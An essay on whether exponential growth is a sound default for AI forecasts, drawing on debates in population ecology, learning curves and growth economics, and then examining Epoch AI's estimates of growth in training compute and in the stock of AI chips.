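# Exponential growth as the default assumption in AI forecasting

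## What a default growth law claims

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same proportion in every equal period of time. Money at compound interest grows this way, and so does a colony of bacteria with plenty to eat. Many forecasts about artificial intelligence start by assuming that AI does too. The forecaster measures how fast some quantity has grown in recent years, extends that rate into the future, and predicts slower or faster growth only if there is a special reason to.

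The quantity that grows may be training compute, capability or the number of instances. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Capability is what the trained model can do. Researchers measure it in several ways, including the time horizon from the evaluation group METR (the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a given probability) and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research institute Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Instances are running copies of a model, each working on a task, and their number can rise without any new training. Compute, capability and instances can grow for different reasons, so a steady growth rate in one is weak evidence about the others.

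### Growth rates, doubling times and logarithmic plots

The growth rate of a quantity is its proportional change per unit of time. Write N for the quantity and r for its growth rate. Then r = (dN/dt)/N, the amount added per year divided by the amount already there. If r stays constant, N follows the exponential curve N(t) = N(0)e^(rt), and the time it takes to double is constant as well:

doubling time = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.693 / r

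Suppose the compute behind the largest training runs grows fivefold each year. Then e^r = 5, so the continuous growth rate r is ln 5 ≈ 1.609 per year, and the doubling time is ln 2 / 1.609 ≈ 0.431 years, or 5.2 months. "Fivefold a year", "up 400% a year" and "a continuous rate of 1.61 per year" all describe this same growth and are easy to confuse.

Small differences in the growth rate compound quickly. A quantity that grows fourfold a year doubles every 6 months, less than a month slower than one that grows fivefold. After five years, the first has multiplied by 1,024 and the second by 3,125, about three times as much.

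Forecasters usually draw such series on a logarithmic plot, where equal distances up the vertical axis represent equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. Exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. If the line bends downward, the growth rate is falling, though absolute gains may still be increasing. For example, a quantity that goes from 100 to 500 one year and to 1,500 the next has slowed from fivefold to threefold growth, but its annual gain has risen from 400 units to 1,000. A twofold error is hard to see on an axis that spans ten orders of magnitude, and a curve that will later level off can look straight in its early years.

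### The exponential law in population ecology

To justify extending a straight line in the data, a forecaster needs a view about default dynamics, meaning how a quantity changes as long as nothing new acts on it. The default determines which outcomes need explaining. If the default is no growth, someone who predicts more compute next year has to say who will pay for it, whereas a default of exponential growth requires an explanation from anyone who predicts a slowdown.

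Ecologists have argued at length about this choice because their textbooks open with exponential growth, although no population sustains it. *Does population ecology have general laws?* (Turchin, 2001) defends starting with exponential growth. Turchin's law states that a population grows or declines exponentially as long as the environment of all its members remains constant. He defines the environment as every influence on births and deaths, including the climate, other species and crowding within the population itself, so a growing population can change its own environment.

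The derivation is short. Numbers change only through births, deaths and migration. Close the population to migration, and the change per unit of time is total births B minus total deaths D. Now suppose that births and deaths are proportional to numbers, at average rates b and d per individual, so that B = bN and D = dN. Then

dN/dt = B − D = bN − dN = (b − d)N = rN

If the birth rate b and death rate d per head are constant, then r = b − d is constant and growth is exponential. A population with 0.5 births and 0.3 deaths per head per year has r = 0.2 and doubles every 3.5 years, whatever its size. The derivation doesn't require r to be positive. With the two rates swapped, r = −0.2 and the population halves every 3.5 years.

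This version assumes identical individuals that reproduce continuously. Turchin relaxes these assumptions one at a time and finds that growth is still exponential. Annual plants and insects follow a discrete form in which each generation is a fixed multiple of the last. Once a population of mixed ages settles into a stable age distribution, every age class grows exponentially. The expected size of a small population still grows exponentially despite chance births and deaths, and the same holds when individuals spread into new territory.

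His most useful extension allows the environment to vary. Good and bad years may alternate, as long as their effect on births and deaths fluctuates around a constant mean with a constant variance. Such an environment is stationary, which means it can fluctuate sharply but has no systematic drift.

Average growth can overstate typical growth. If a population doubles in good years and halves in bad ones, with even odds, the average yearly multiple is 1.25, so its expected size grows by 25% a year. Yet any run with as many good years as bad ends where it began. The expected size grows because a few lucky runs become enormous. A forecaster who wants the typical outcome should average the logarithms of the yearly multiples, which here gives zero, or no growth.

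### The analogy with inertia

Turchin calls this a law because it resembles Newton's first law, the law of inertia, under which a body keeps its velocity unless a force acts on it. He draws four parallels between the laws.

The law of inertia describes how a body moves when no forces act on it. Similarly, the exponential law describes how a population changes when the conditions governing its births and deaths don't change systematically. Turchin argues that neither law can be tested directly, because nobody can observe a body free of all forces or keep a growing population's environment constant for long. Sooner or later the population's members crowd one another, run short of food, or are killed by predators and disease. Scientists can test only what follows from each law in combination with other principles.

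Both statements also look self-evident in retrospect, but Turchin argues that they have some content because each had a serious rival. Aristotle taught that bodies come to rest when no force acts on them, and people believed this until Galileo and Newton.

The remaining parallel concerns use. Newton needed further laws to predict the fall of an apple, and inertia gave him the place to start. Ecologists likewise begin with a constant r and then let it depend on causes:

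r = (dN/dt)/N = f(density, food, predators, weather, …)

Researchers who study populations use yearly counts to calculate the realised growth rate, ln(N_t / N_(t−1)), for each year, then use regression to find out what made it change. The exponential law is their reason for explaining the growth rate rather than the size of the population. An analyst of training compute can use the same method without believing that compute will grow exponentially for another decade.

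### Like produces like

The rival to exponential growth is spontaneous generation. As late as the nineteenth century many scientists believed that living things could arise from nonliving matter, and in the Middle Ages people thought that dirty laundry bred mice. Turchin works out what population ecology would look like if they had been right. Let organisms appear at a constant rate S, on top of ordinary births and deaths:

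dN/dt = S + rN

S depends on the amount of dirty laundry, not the number of mice, so it has no per-head equivalent. When N is close to zero, rN is negligible and the population grows linearly, as N(t) = N(0) + St.

If spontaneous arrivals add S = 100 organisms a year and the yearly birth rate exceeds the death rate by r = 0.2 per organism, births minus deaths match spontaneous arrivals when the population reaches S/r = 500. Growth is close to linear well below that number and close to exponential well above it. The exponential law therefore depends on the empirical fact that organisms come only from other organisms and that twice as many parents have twice as many young. The law is the wrong default where newcomers come from another source.

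Turchin notes that the same equation also describes a habitat that cannot sustain its own population and depends on a steady flow of immigrants. The ecologist Bertram Murray went further and proposed, as a first law of population dynamics, that a population with constant survival rates at each age and a constant number of recruits each year stays in a steady state. Turchin simplifies this to dN/dt = S − dN. If 1,000 recruits arrive each year (S) and a tenth of the population dies (d), the population settles at 10,000. Turchin objects that the recruits arrive whether there are a million adults or none, which amounts to spontaneous generation. He adds that the steady state comes from the assumption, not from any mechanism that lowers births or raises deaths under crowding, much as Aristotle thought bodies come to rest by nature, while Newton explained it by friction.

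The objection is convincing for mice, but less obviously so for manufactured things. A chip factory's rate of production depends on the factory, and chips already in use do not produce new ones. The number of chips grows exponentially only if something ties new production to the existing stock, such as reinvesting the money that the stock earns.

### Self-limitation and the logistic curve

Turchin does not think that exponential growth lasts. He puts beside it a principle of self-limitation, a fall in the growth rate that the size of the population itself causes. He first considers defining this through a ceiling N* above which the population must shrink. The trouble is that the ceiling moves. Animals defend smaller territories when food is abundant, so the same valley holds more of them in a good year. He therefore prefers a condition on the slope:

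∂r/∂N < 0 for large enough N

If everything else is held fixed, adding individuals lowers the growth rate. This condition applies only at high density because a sparse population's growth rate may not depend on the number of individuals, or may even rise with it, as when individuals find mates more easily. Ecologists call this rise the Allee effect.

The logistic curve, the most familiar model of self-limitation, is a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, that starts nearly exponential, passes an inflection point and levels off. In the 1920s the biologist Raymond Pearl promoted it as the general law of population growth. Turchin finds it useful but considers it too special a case to be that law. The logistic equation assumes that the growth rate falls in a straight line as numbers rise, that there is no noise, and that crowding acts without delay. If the growth rate falls along a curve instead, the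 S becomes lopsided. Noise turns the final level into a range of fluctuation. Delays matter most, since a population that responds late to crowding can overshoot its limit and then cycle or behave chaotically. Unlike the exponential model, which kept its shape when Turchin added complications of this kind, the logistic model changes shape, and few real populations follow the textbook S.

The premise that nothing grows forever therefore doesn't by itself justify a particular sigmoid for AI. Self-limitation guarantees that growth slows at some size, but it doesn't determine that size, the shape of the slowdown, or whether growth ends in a plateau.

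### Law or truism

Ecologists and philosophers do not agree on what kind of statement the exponential law is. Alan Berryman (2003), in *On principles, laws and theory in population ecology*, accepts it as the baseline for his field but doubts that it belongs to ecology. Savings accounts and radioactive decay follow the same progression, so it may be better to regard it as general mathematics that also applies to populations. He calls it a founding principle, self-evident for any population with unlimited resources. Turchin similarly prefers to treat exponential growth as a theorem that follows from the conservation of numbers and from births and deaths in proportion to population.

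On that reading, it is a truism that a constant growth rate produces an exponential curve, but the premise that births are proportional to population could be false, as the case of spontaneous generation showed. A forecaster who defends exponential growth in AI by saying that it is "just what constant growth rates imply" has given no reason to think the growth rate is constant.

Other critics think exponential growth doesn't deserve the comparison with Newton's first law. Dale Lockwood (2008), in *When Logic Fails Ecology*, rejects both exponential and logistic growth as laws. *Ecology is not rocket science* (2007) makes a fuller case, beginning with a correction to the physics. Newton's first law covers any body on which the net force is zero, such as a book at rest on a desk or an object falling at terminal velocity. Exponential growth has no such everyday examples. Two insects whose descendants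 double each generation would number more than a trillion after 40 generations, and after about 175 they would outnumber the atoms in the Earth. Physical forces also add up in a regular way, whereas the influences on a population interact. And the law seems to be wrong about what would happen if conditions changed. It implies that an overharvested species will rebound when the harvesting stops, but many do not.

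Mark Colyvan and Lev Ginzburg (2010), in *Analogical Thinking in Ecology*, reply that these critics compare real ecology with schoolroom physics. Physicists rely on point masses and incompressible fluids, which are no more realistic than a population with unlimited food, and velocities in special relativity do not simply add either. They grant that some systems may have zero net force, but deny that the first law is only about those systems. They treat a law as a baseline and look for explanations when something departs from it. If a population fails to grow as the equation predicts, the ecologist infers some complicating factor, just as the physicist infers air resistance when a snowflake falls more slowly than a rock.

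If every departure from the law counts as evidence of a complicating factor, as this reply suggests, then no record of growth could count against the law. Nor could the law support a forecast by itself, because a forecaster would also need to know which complicating factors will turn up. Viorel Pâslaru (2022) makes a related complaint about explanation in *Laws of Ecology and Their Promise of Explanations*, arguing that even where a law describes the default state, most of the explanation comes from the mechanisms behind the departures, and finding them is the hard part.

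Murray (2001), in *Are ecological and evolutionary theories scientific?*, distinguishes generalisations that scientists draw from observation, such as Boyle's law of gases, from the imaginative axioms of a deductive theory, such as Newton's laws, which often refer to things that nobody observes. Turchin's law is an axiom like Newton's. A straight line through past AI data is at best a generalisation like Boyle's, and having the same equation as Turchin's law does not give it the authority of a foundational principle.

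In *Ecological laws* (2005), the philosopher Marc Lange offers a stricter test, which he develops using the relation between an island's area and its number of species, not exponential growth. A law must be more than a true generalisation; it must be one that would still have held under a wide range of circumstances that never came about. Every cube of solid gold is smaller than a cubic mile, but only by accident, since someone rich enough could have built a bigger one. Every cube of uranium-235 is also smaller than a cubic mile, but in this case the physics of chain reactions makes a larger one impossible. For a field such as ecology, Lange requires that the laws, taken together, stay reliable under every supposition that matters to the field and is consistent with those laws. Small disturbances do not count against a law, but the important causes must appear either in the law or in its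 "other things being equal" clause.

One of his examples fits AI trends closely. The position of a car's accelerator pedal determines its top speed on a flat, dry road, and this relation correctly predicts how fast the car would have gone if the driver had pressed harder. The relation fails if someone alters the engine. A growth trend may likewise hold through ordinary ups and downs in funding or demand but break when the industry behind it changes. Its past steadiness shows only that it held through the disturbances that actually happened.

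Researchers also disagree about what persists. Ginzburg, who proposed the analogy with inertia in 1986, wrote the default as d²(ln N)/dt² = 0, which says that the growth rate does not change. This is equivalent to a constant r, but the two views differ on how the environment affects growth. In the standard models, the environment sets the growth rate. Colyvan and Ginzburg (2003), in *Galilean turn in population ecology*, explore the alternative that it sets how fast the growth rate changes. If a population is put back into its old surroundings after a few good years, the standard models return it to its old growth rate at once, while in the alternative the rate carries over until something lowers it. Berryman considers the second derivative unnecessary, arguing that Newton had to work with acceleration because he did not know what had set the planets moving, whereas ecologists know that growth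 rates come from births and deaths.

People who speak of the "momentum" of AI progress assume something like Ginzburg's version. Turchin's law doesn't support that assumption, because in his account a growth rate lasts only as long as its causes do.

### Three claims in one forecast

"Compute will keep growing exponentially unless something intervenes" sounds like a single assertion. It contains three, and forecasters often run them together:

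- The past trend was exponential. This is a claim about the record, and a logarithmic plot with enough points on it can support or undermine it.
- The trend will stay exponential if conditions hold. This is a claim about mechanism. It requires that additions be proportional to what is already there, and that somebody can say what the relevant conditions are.
- Conditions will hold. This is a prediction about money, materials, electricity, policy and anything else that affects the growth rate.

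Each of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, all the animals in a barren valley might come over a mountain pass from a population that doubles every three years. If the flow of migrants also doubles every three years, the valley's numbers will soon do the same, and their logarithmic plot will be a straight line. But the animals in the valley are not producing the growth. If the pass is blocked, the growth ends, although nothing in the valley has changed. Conversely, a population may reproduce in proportion to its numbers while its climate slowly worsens. Its logarithmic plot bends, but the conditional claim is still true of it.

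Turchin's argument concerns only the conditional claim. He accepts that claim for populations but denies that the conditions can hold indefinitely, because growth itself causes the crowding that ends them. The phrase "unless something intervenes" obscures this. A government that halts training runs is intervening in the ordinary sense, but when an industry grows until it can't find enough electricity, its environment is no longer stationary even though nobody has intervened. Evidence that nobody plans to stop AI development is therefore far from enough to show that the conditions will hold.

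An ecologist can check the conditional claim for animals by counting births and deaths per head at different population sizes. To check it for compute, capability or the number of AI instances, a forecaster first has to specify what corresponds to births and whether it scales with the amount already there.

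## How constant rates produce exponential growth

A quantity can grow exponentially in three ways, only the first of which involves anything like births. In self-reproducing growth, the quantity makes more of itself. In driven growth, an output follows inputs that are growing exponentially. In product growth, several factors multiply, so their growth rates add. All three produce a straight line on a logarithmic plot, so a forecaster can't tell from the plot which of these conditions must hold for the growth to continue next year.

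### Self-reproducing growth

Turchin's exponential law covers this route for living things. Machines can follow it too if money links the old ones to the new. Imagine a company that rents out N machines. Each earns e a year after running costs, and a new one costs c. The company spends a share s of its earnings on new machines, while a share d of the existing ones wears out each year. Then

dN/dt = (s·e/c − d)N

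Suppose each machine earns 60% of the price of a new one every year, the company spends all of those earnings on new machines, and a tenth of the machines wear out every year. The fleet then grows at a rate of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 a year, so it doubles every 17 months, whether it has a hundred machines or a million.

The premise is that earnings, prices, reinvestment and wear per machine stay the same as the fleet grows. Earnings are the most likely to fall, because a company with many more machines may have to lower the rent it charges to keep them all busy. Growth would then limit itself through prices. If earnings fall to 30% of the price of a new machine, the growth rate drops to 0.2 and the fleet takes three and a half years to double.

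### Driven growth

The valley whose animals all came over a mountain pass was a case of driven growth. More generally, suppose that an output Y depends on an input I through a power law, Y = A·I^k. If the input grows at a constant rate g, then

Y(t) = A·(I(0)e^(gt))^k = Y(0)e^(kgt)

and the output grows at the constant rate kg. With k = 0.5, an input that quadruples every year gives an output that doubles every year.

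Exponential growth in the output requires the input to keep growing at a constant rate and the relation between the two to remain a power law with the same exponent. If, for example, every tenfold increase in the input instead adds the same number of points to the output, exponential growth in the input produces only linear growth in the output.

The best-studied case of driven growth links two famous regularities in technology. One is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Researchers now also use the name for the exponential improvement of any technology over time. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) applied this general version, in which improvement depends only on time, to 53 technologies whose costs tend to fall exponentially, each at its own rate.

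Wright's law uses cumulative production in place of time. In 1936 Theodore Wright found that the cost of an aircraft design fell as a power law of the number of aircraft already built. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) recounts that he attributed this to workers gaining experience and getting better tools. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (2021) sets out a broader form of the law that covers improvements in speed or quality as well as cost.

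Write x for cumulative production and C for unit cost. Wright's law is

C = B·x^(−w)

where B and w are positive constants. Now let cumulative production grow exponentially, x(t) = x(0)e^(rt). Substituting gives

C(t) = B·x(0)^(−w)·e^(−wrt) = C(0)e^(−wrt)

Cost falls exponentially at the rate wr, which is Moore's law in its general form. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%, w is about 0.32. With cumulative production growing by 40% a year, the cost then falls by about 10% a year and halves every 6.4 years. If that growth slows to 10% a year, the cost falls by only 3% a year on the same learning curve and takes about 23 years to halve.

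For cost to keep falling at a constant rate over time, production has to keep growing exponentially. A factory that makes 100 units every year has made 100 in total after one year, 200 after two, 400 after four and 800 after eight. Its costs still fall, but each further 20% reduction takes twice as long as the one before.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, credit Sahal with first pointing out, in 1979, that exponentially rising production and exponentially falling costs together give Wright's law. Any two of these three regularities imply the third. This makes it hard to infer causes from the data. If a cost falls exponentially over time for reasons unrelated to production, and production happens to be growing exponentially, the plot of cost against production will look like a perfect learning curve.

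Lafond and colleagues compared forecasts from Wright's law, which ties costs to cumulative production, with forecasts from a plain time trend. Using data on 51 products and technologies, they repeatedly fitted each law to a few years of data and then forecast later years whose outcomes they already knew. They gave Wright's law the true production figures for those later years, but it still performed only about as well as the time trend, because cumulative production in their data mostly follows a smooth exponential. Wright's law could do much better only where production growth had fluctuated a great deal, since only then can a statistician tell whether costs depend on production or on time.

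It is also not settled how much of the fall in cost comes from production. Lafond and colleagues list several complications. Lower prices may raise sales, so falling costs may cause higher production and not the reverse. Firms may spend more on research because they expect large future sales. Some technologies have also improved markedly while very little was being produced. The Second World War is a useful case because governments ordered weapons out of need, not because prices had fallen. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites a study of military products from those years in which growing experience and a separate time trend contributed about equally to the fall in costs.

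If the answer is half-and-half, a slowdown in production would slow the trend, but by less than Wright's law alone implies. A forecaster can ignore the question as long as production keeps growing at its old rate, but it becomes urgent when the forecast is about a slowdown.

### Product growth

Some quantities are products of several factors. Take a firm's total computing power, which is the number of its machines multiplied by their average speed. If the number doubles every year and the speed rises by half, total power triples. On a logarithmic scale multiplication becomes addition, so for Z = A·B·C

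growth rate of Z = growth rate of A + growth rate of B + growth rate of C

When the firm stops adding machines but keeps replacing old ones with faster ones, its computing power still grows by half each year, though the doubling time lengthens from 7.6 months to 20.5. The product of several growing factors therefore tends to slow in steps as one factor after another stops growing, and a drop in the growth rate does not necessarily mean that growth is about to end.

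For the total to grow at a constant rate, either every factor must grow at a constant rate or changes in the factors' growth rates must cancel out, which they can do for a long time. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, which looks like one steady process. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) breaks the growth since the 1950s into its sources and finds that much of it came from contributions that can't continue indefinitely, including rising levels of education and a rising share of resources devoted to research. Years of schooling are limited by lifespan, and the share of resources devoted to research can't exceed 100%. Little in the overall growth rate over those 150 years showed that it depended on such contributions.

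Unlike a product, a sum of quantities that grow at different constant rates does not itself grow at a constant rate. Imagine an industry with two parts, one of 90 units that grows by 10% a year and one of 10 units that doubles every year. The total grows by 19% in the first year and by 72% in the sixth, although neither part's growth rate has changed, because the faster-growing part has become most of the total. Someone who saw only the total could easily mistake this for a rise in the underlying growth rates.

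### The linearity critique

All three routes require something to grow at a constant rate. Growth economists have disputed how exact this requirement is. Jones (1998), in *Population and Ideas*, observes that every growth model is linear in the sense that it contains a quantity whose yearly increase is proportional to its size. Economists have given this role to capital, skills, ideas and population. Because the result depends on this assumption, Jones thinks it should have an intuitive and compelling justification. The need for one is known as the linearity critique.

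To see why it matters, replace exact proportionality with a general power p:

dX/dt = gX^p

If the yearly additions to X are gX^p, the growth rate is gX^(p−1). This is the constant g when p = 1, but for any other p it changes as X grows. Values of p near 1 give similar results at first. If X doubles, its yearly additions multiply by 1.87 when p is 0.9, by 2 when p is 1, and by 2.14 when p is 1.1.

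If X starts at 1, then for p other than 1 the solution is

X(t) = [1 + (1 − p)gt]^(1/(1−p))

and for p = 1 it is e^(gt). With g = 1 a year, the three values of p give these results:

| p | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.2 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 148 | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 9.3 | 1,024 | infinity |

When p is below 1, X grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When p is above 1, growth is superexponential, meaning that the growth rate rises and doubling times shorten. Here X reaches infinity at ten years, which no real quantity can do, so the equation must stop applying before then.

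These curves would be hard to tell apart from a two-year record. The table makes this look easier than it is because it uses the same g throughout, whereas a forecaster has to estimate g from the data. Suppose that X rises from 1 to 7.4 over two years, and choose g separately for each p so that all three curves pass through both points. Between those points, the other two curves stay within about 5% of the exponential. Few measurements of AI are that precise, so a two-year record usually won't show whether growth is slowing, steady or heading for an explosion. Yet at ten years the fitted curves reach about 1,700 for p = 0.9, 22,000 for p = 1 and 19 billion for p = 1.1.

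How close p must be to 1 depends on how far ahead the forecaster wants to look. With p = 0.99 and g = 1, X reaches about 13,800 after ten years instead of the 22,000 it would reach with p = 1, a minor error for a quantity that has doubled some 14 times. A small departure from linearity therefore matters little in a forecast for the next few years, but it makes a forecast over many more doublings unreliable.

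Kremer (1993) modelled the growth of the human population as superexponential. He assumed that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. He also assumed that technology limits the population, so population growth follows technological growth. Together, these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which is the case p = 2. He argued that the long-run history of population and technology is consistent with this model. The pattern did not last, and the growth rate of the world's population has fallen since the 1960s.

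The standard models of the 1990s put p = 1 in the production of ideas. In Paul Romer's model of 1990, a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate forever, and twice as many researchers make it grow twice as fast. Jones pointed out that research effort had risen enormously while growth had not sped up. He replaced Romer's equation with one in which existing ideas help less. If A is the level of technology and R the number of researchers,

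dA/dt = aRA^p, with p below 1

The growth rate of A is now aRA^(p−1), which falls as A rises unless the number of researchers rises too. It stays constant when R grows at a constant rate n that just makes up the loss, and then

growth rate of A = n/(1 − p)

With p = 0.8, a research workforce that grows by 5% a year sustains technological growth of 25% a year. The value of p no longer has to be exact, since any value below 1 will do, but the number of researchers must grow exponentially. The model now assumes linearity in people rather than in ideas. Jones thinks the assumption belongs there because people do reproduce in proportion to their number. In his account, this population growth drives growth in ideas.

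A knife-edge condition is one that holds only if a parameter has exactly the right value. In *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, Growiec (2010) shows that every model that produces exponential growth needs such a condition, because the assumption of exponential growth itself creates the requirement. He finds the same for other regular forms, including the logistic curve. A forecaster who rejects exponential growth because it depends on a knife-edge condition would therefore have the same objection to a logistic curve.

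Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) dispute the knife-edge critique, arguing that the theory of growth through innovation is more general than the critique suggests. The historical record also counts against the critique. Horii (2023), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, notes that income per person has grown at a remarkably stable rate for decades in most developed countries, although observations of firms and industries haven't confirmed the exact condition that the theories need. Evidently something can hold a growth rate steady for a long time without anyone knowing what it is. The critique is a reason to look for that cause and for when it might stop, but it doesn't prove that steady growth is impossible.

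### The research effort behind Moore's law

Moore's law is the exponential that people cite most often when they forecast progress in computing. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for what had kept it steady. The paper's other two authors are John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Their method starts from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

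"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates research productivity by dividing the growth rate by the effective number of researchers. It infers that number from spending on research and development, weighting researchers by pay so that less able, lower-paid recruits count for less.

From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady continuous rate of 35% a year, doubling every two years. Over the same period the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. On these figures, the smooth growth of Moore's law was driven by a research input that itself grew by about 7% a year, doubling roughly every decade.

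In Jones's equation, a research workforce growing at a continuous 6.7% a year and transistor counts growing at 35% imply that 1 − p is about 0.19. If the industry had kept its workforce at the 1971 level for those 43 years, transistor counts would have risen about 1,200-fold instead of more than 3 million-fold. Their growth rate would have fallen from 35% to about 9% a year, lengthening the doubling time from two years to nearly eight. This estimate assumes that twice as many researchers always make twice the progress, which is optimistic for large teams.

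Supporters of Romer's model had suggested that the economy keeps adding new products, so total research effort can rise while the effort per product stays the same. Bloom and colleagues studied individual products to test this defence. In chips, crop yields and treatments for disease, they found that research effort had risen and research productivity had fallen. The decline ranged from 1.2-fold to 25-fold for cancers and heart disease. They estimate that US research effort has to double every 13 years to keep the economy growing at its current rate.

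Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object to nearly every step of Bloom and colleagues' argument, most strikingly the unit of measurement. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as whatever raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage, and by that definition research productivity fell 18-fold. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity rose more than 64,000-fold, because chips gained over a million times as many transistors in 2014 as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues also change the definition between cases. For medicine, they count years of life saved, because life expectancy has risen linearly, but for crop yields, which have also risen linearly, they keep the percentage definition.

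Leaving out the research that chip firms do on other things reduces the factor from 18 to 8, an adjustment that Bloom and colleagues made themselves. Guzey and colleagues then suppose that half of the remaining work had nothing to do with transistor density, that the best talent had moved into software, and that ageing firms had become less efficient. With those assumptions the factor falls to one half, which would mean that progress got easier. They offer this as an exercise to show how fragile the estimate is, and say they find it implausible that the required number of researchers really stayed constant.

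For the economy as a whole, they argue that total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that additional labour and capital don't explain, is a poor measure of innovation. In the United States it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, even though the transistor count of a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 over the same period.

In their reply, which the critics print as an appendix, the authors agree that ideas have no natural unit. They say they are asking whether exponential growth is getting harder to sustain. If an industry manages only linear growth while its research effort multiplies, that strengthens their case. They also ask whether anyone believes that as many researchers of equal quality were working on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005.

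The reply is convincing on the question that matters for extrapolation, which is whether a constant number of researchers can produce constant exponential growth. Guzey and colleagues themselves concede that the answer depends only on the growth rate and the number of researchers, not on how an idea is defined. The objections to the factor of 18 are stronger, but they mostly change how fast the input had to grow. With a factor of 8, research effort still had to double about every 14 years, and with a factor of 4 about every 22. Not everyone agrees that effort was decisive. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* interprets patent evidence as suggesting that long-run improvement doesn't depend on measures of effort such as the total number of patents. But the number of patents is at best an indirect sign of how many people are working on a problem.

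One objection is that falling productivity within a field doesn't rule out new fields that start afresh. Guzey and colleagues point out that anyone who had studied vacuum tubes would have missed the transistor. This objection matters much more for forecasts of AI capability than for forecasts of transistor counts, which involve a single technology, because researchers may raise capability by methods that nobody has tried yet.

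### Which route, and which rate

The questions to ask of any AI trend are which route produced it and which rate must stay constant for it to continue. Take a company whose computing power has tripled every year for four years. Several histories could lie behind the same line:

- The company bought its machines with the money that earlier machines earned. What must stay constant is the return on each machine relative to the price of a new one. Evidence that returns are falling as the fleet grows would be a warning, even in a year when the fleet tripled again.
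- Outside investors paid, and tripled their contributions each year. Returns may be poor without any effect so far, but the contributions have to keep tripling. Another four years would require 81 times the present sum per year.
- Spending doubled each year while each dollar bought half as much computing power again. Both rates have to hold, or one has to rise as the other falls. A forecaster should find out how long each factor can last before adding them together.

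Most real trends mix these routes, and the mixture can change. A company may start with investors' money and later fund its growth from earnings. A capability trend may depend on growth in training compute and, as Moore's law did, on growth in the number of researchers. In that case, the rates to watch are those of the inputs. If AI systems do much of the research themselves, the output starts to increase its own input, and the value of p matters again.

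The test is most informative when an input departs from its usual growth rate. If investment stalls for a year and computing power keeps tripling, investment was not driving that growth. When every input grows smoothly, as production did for most of the technologies that Lafond and colleagues examined, the data fit several explanations equally well. The forecaster then has to look at budgets, orders and payrolls to choose between them.

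## What compute growth is made of and what limits it

Epoch AI uses public evidence such as chip companies' sales reports, building permit applications, and satellite photos of data center sites to estimate how fast the largest training runs are growing and how fast the world is adding AI chips. These two rates have different causes and would slow for different reasons, though forecasters often quote them as if they were one.

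### Growth in training runs and in chips

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval four- to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months, and is now some 10,000 times greater than it was then. These figures come from the November 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* and describe the five models with the most training compute at any given time. Epoch AI finds similar growth, 4.4-fold a year, across AI models since 2010.

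The estimate that the largest training runs have grown fivefold a year since 2020 rests mostly on data from 2020 to 2025. Researchers have little data on closed frontier models released after early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The largest run in Epoch AI's records is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 operations by November 2026, but no public data confirm that it did.

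The usual unit for the stock of chips is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 processor. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 2.7- to 4.1-fold.

That estimate already needs revising. Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the researchers fitted their trend to the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, not to the accumulated stock. If sales grew at a constant rate, the stock would soon grow at the same rate, because it is the sum of past sales. But sales have not grown steadily. Epoch AI found that they grew roughly sixfold in 2023, as customers rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.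 Its newer estimate, in *AI chips* under 29 October 2026, is that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A single trend fitted to data from 2022 onward averages the 2023 surge with the slower growth since.

When sales growth slows, growth in the total stock of compute slows more gradually. By the end of 2025 companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates that the stock had tripled during that year, so about 13 million of them were new. If yearly additions grow 2.5-fold each year, to 33 million in 2026 and 83 million in 2027, the stock grows 2.7-fold in 2026, 2.6-fold in 2027, and closer to 2.5-fold in each later year. This fits Epoch AI's finding in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Capacity for running AI agents, which also depends on memory and on the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold.

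The choice of rate matters because 3.3-fold annual growth multiplies the stock by about 390 over five years, while 2.5-fold growth multiplies it by about 98. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further, to below 2.5-fold, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips as of the quarter that ended in July 2026. Meanwhile, Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters.

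### Why the largest runs outgrow the stock

The chip stock is the number of operations the world's chips can perform per second. A training run's compute is the total number of operations it performs, which is its operations per second multiplied by its length. The compute of the largest run can therefore grow faster than the chip stock if the largest runs get longer or use a larger share of the world's chips.

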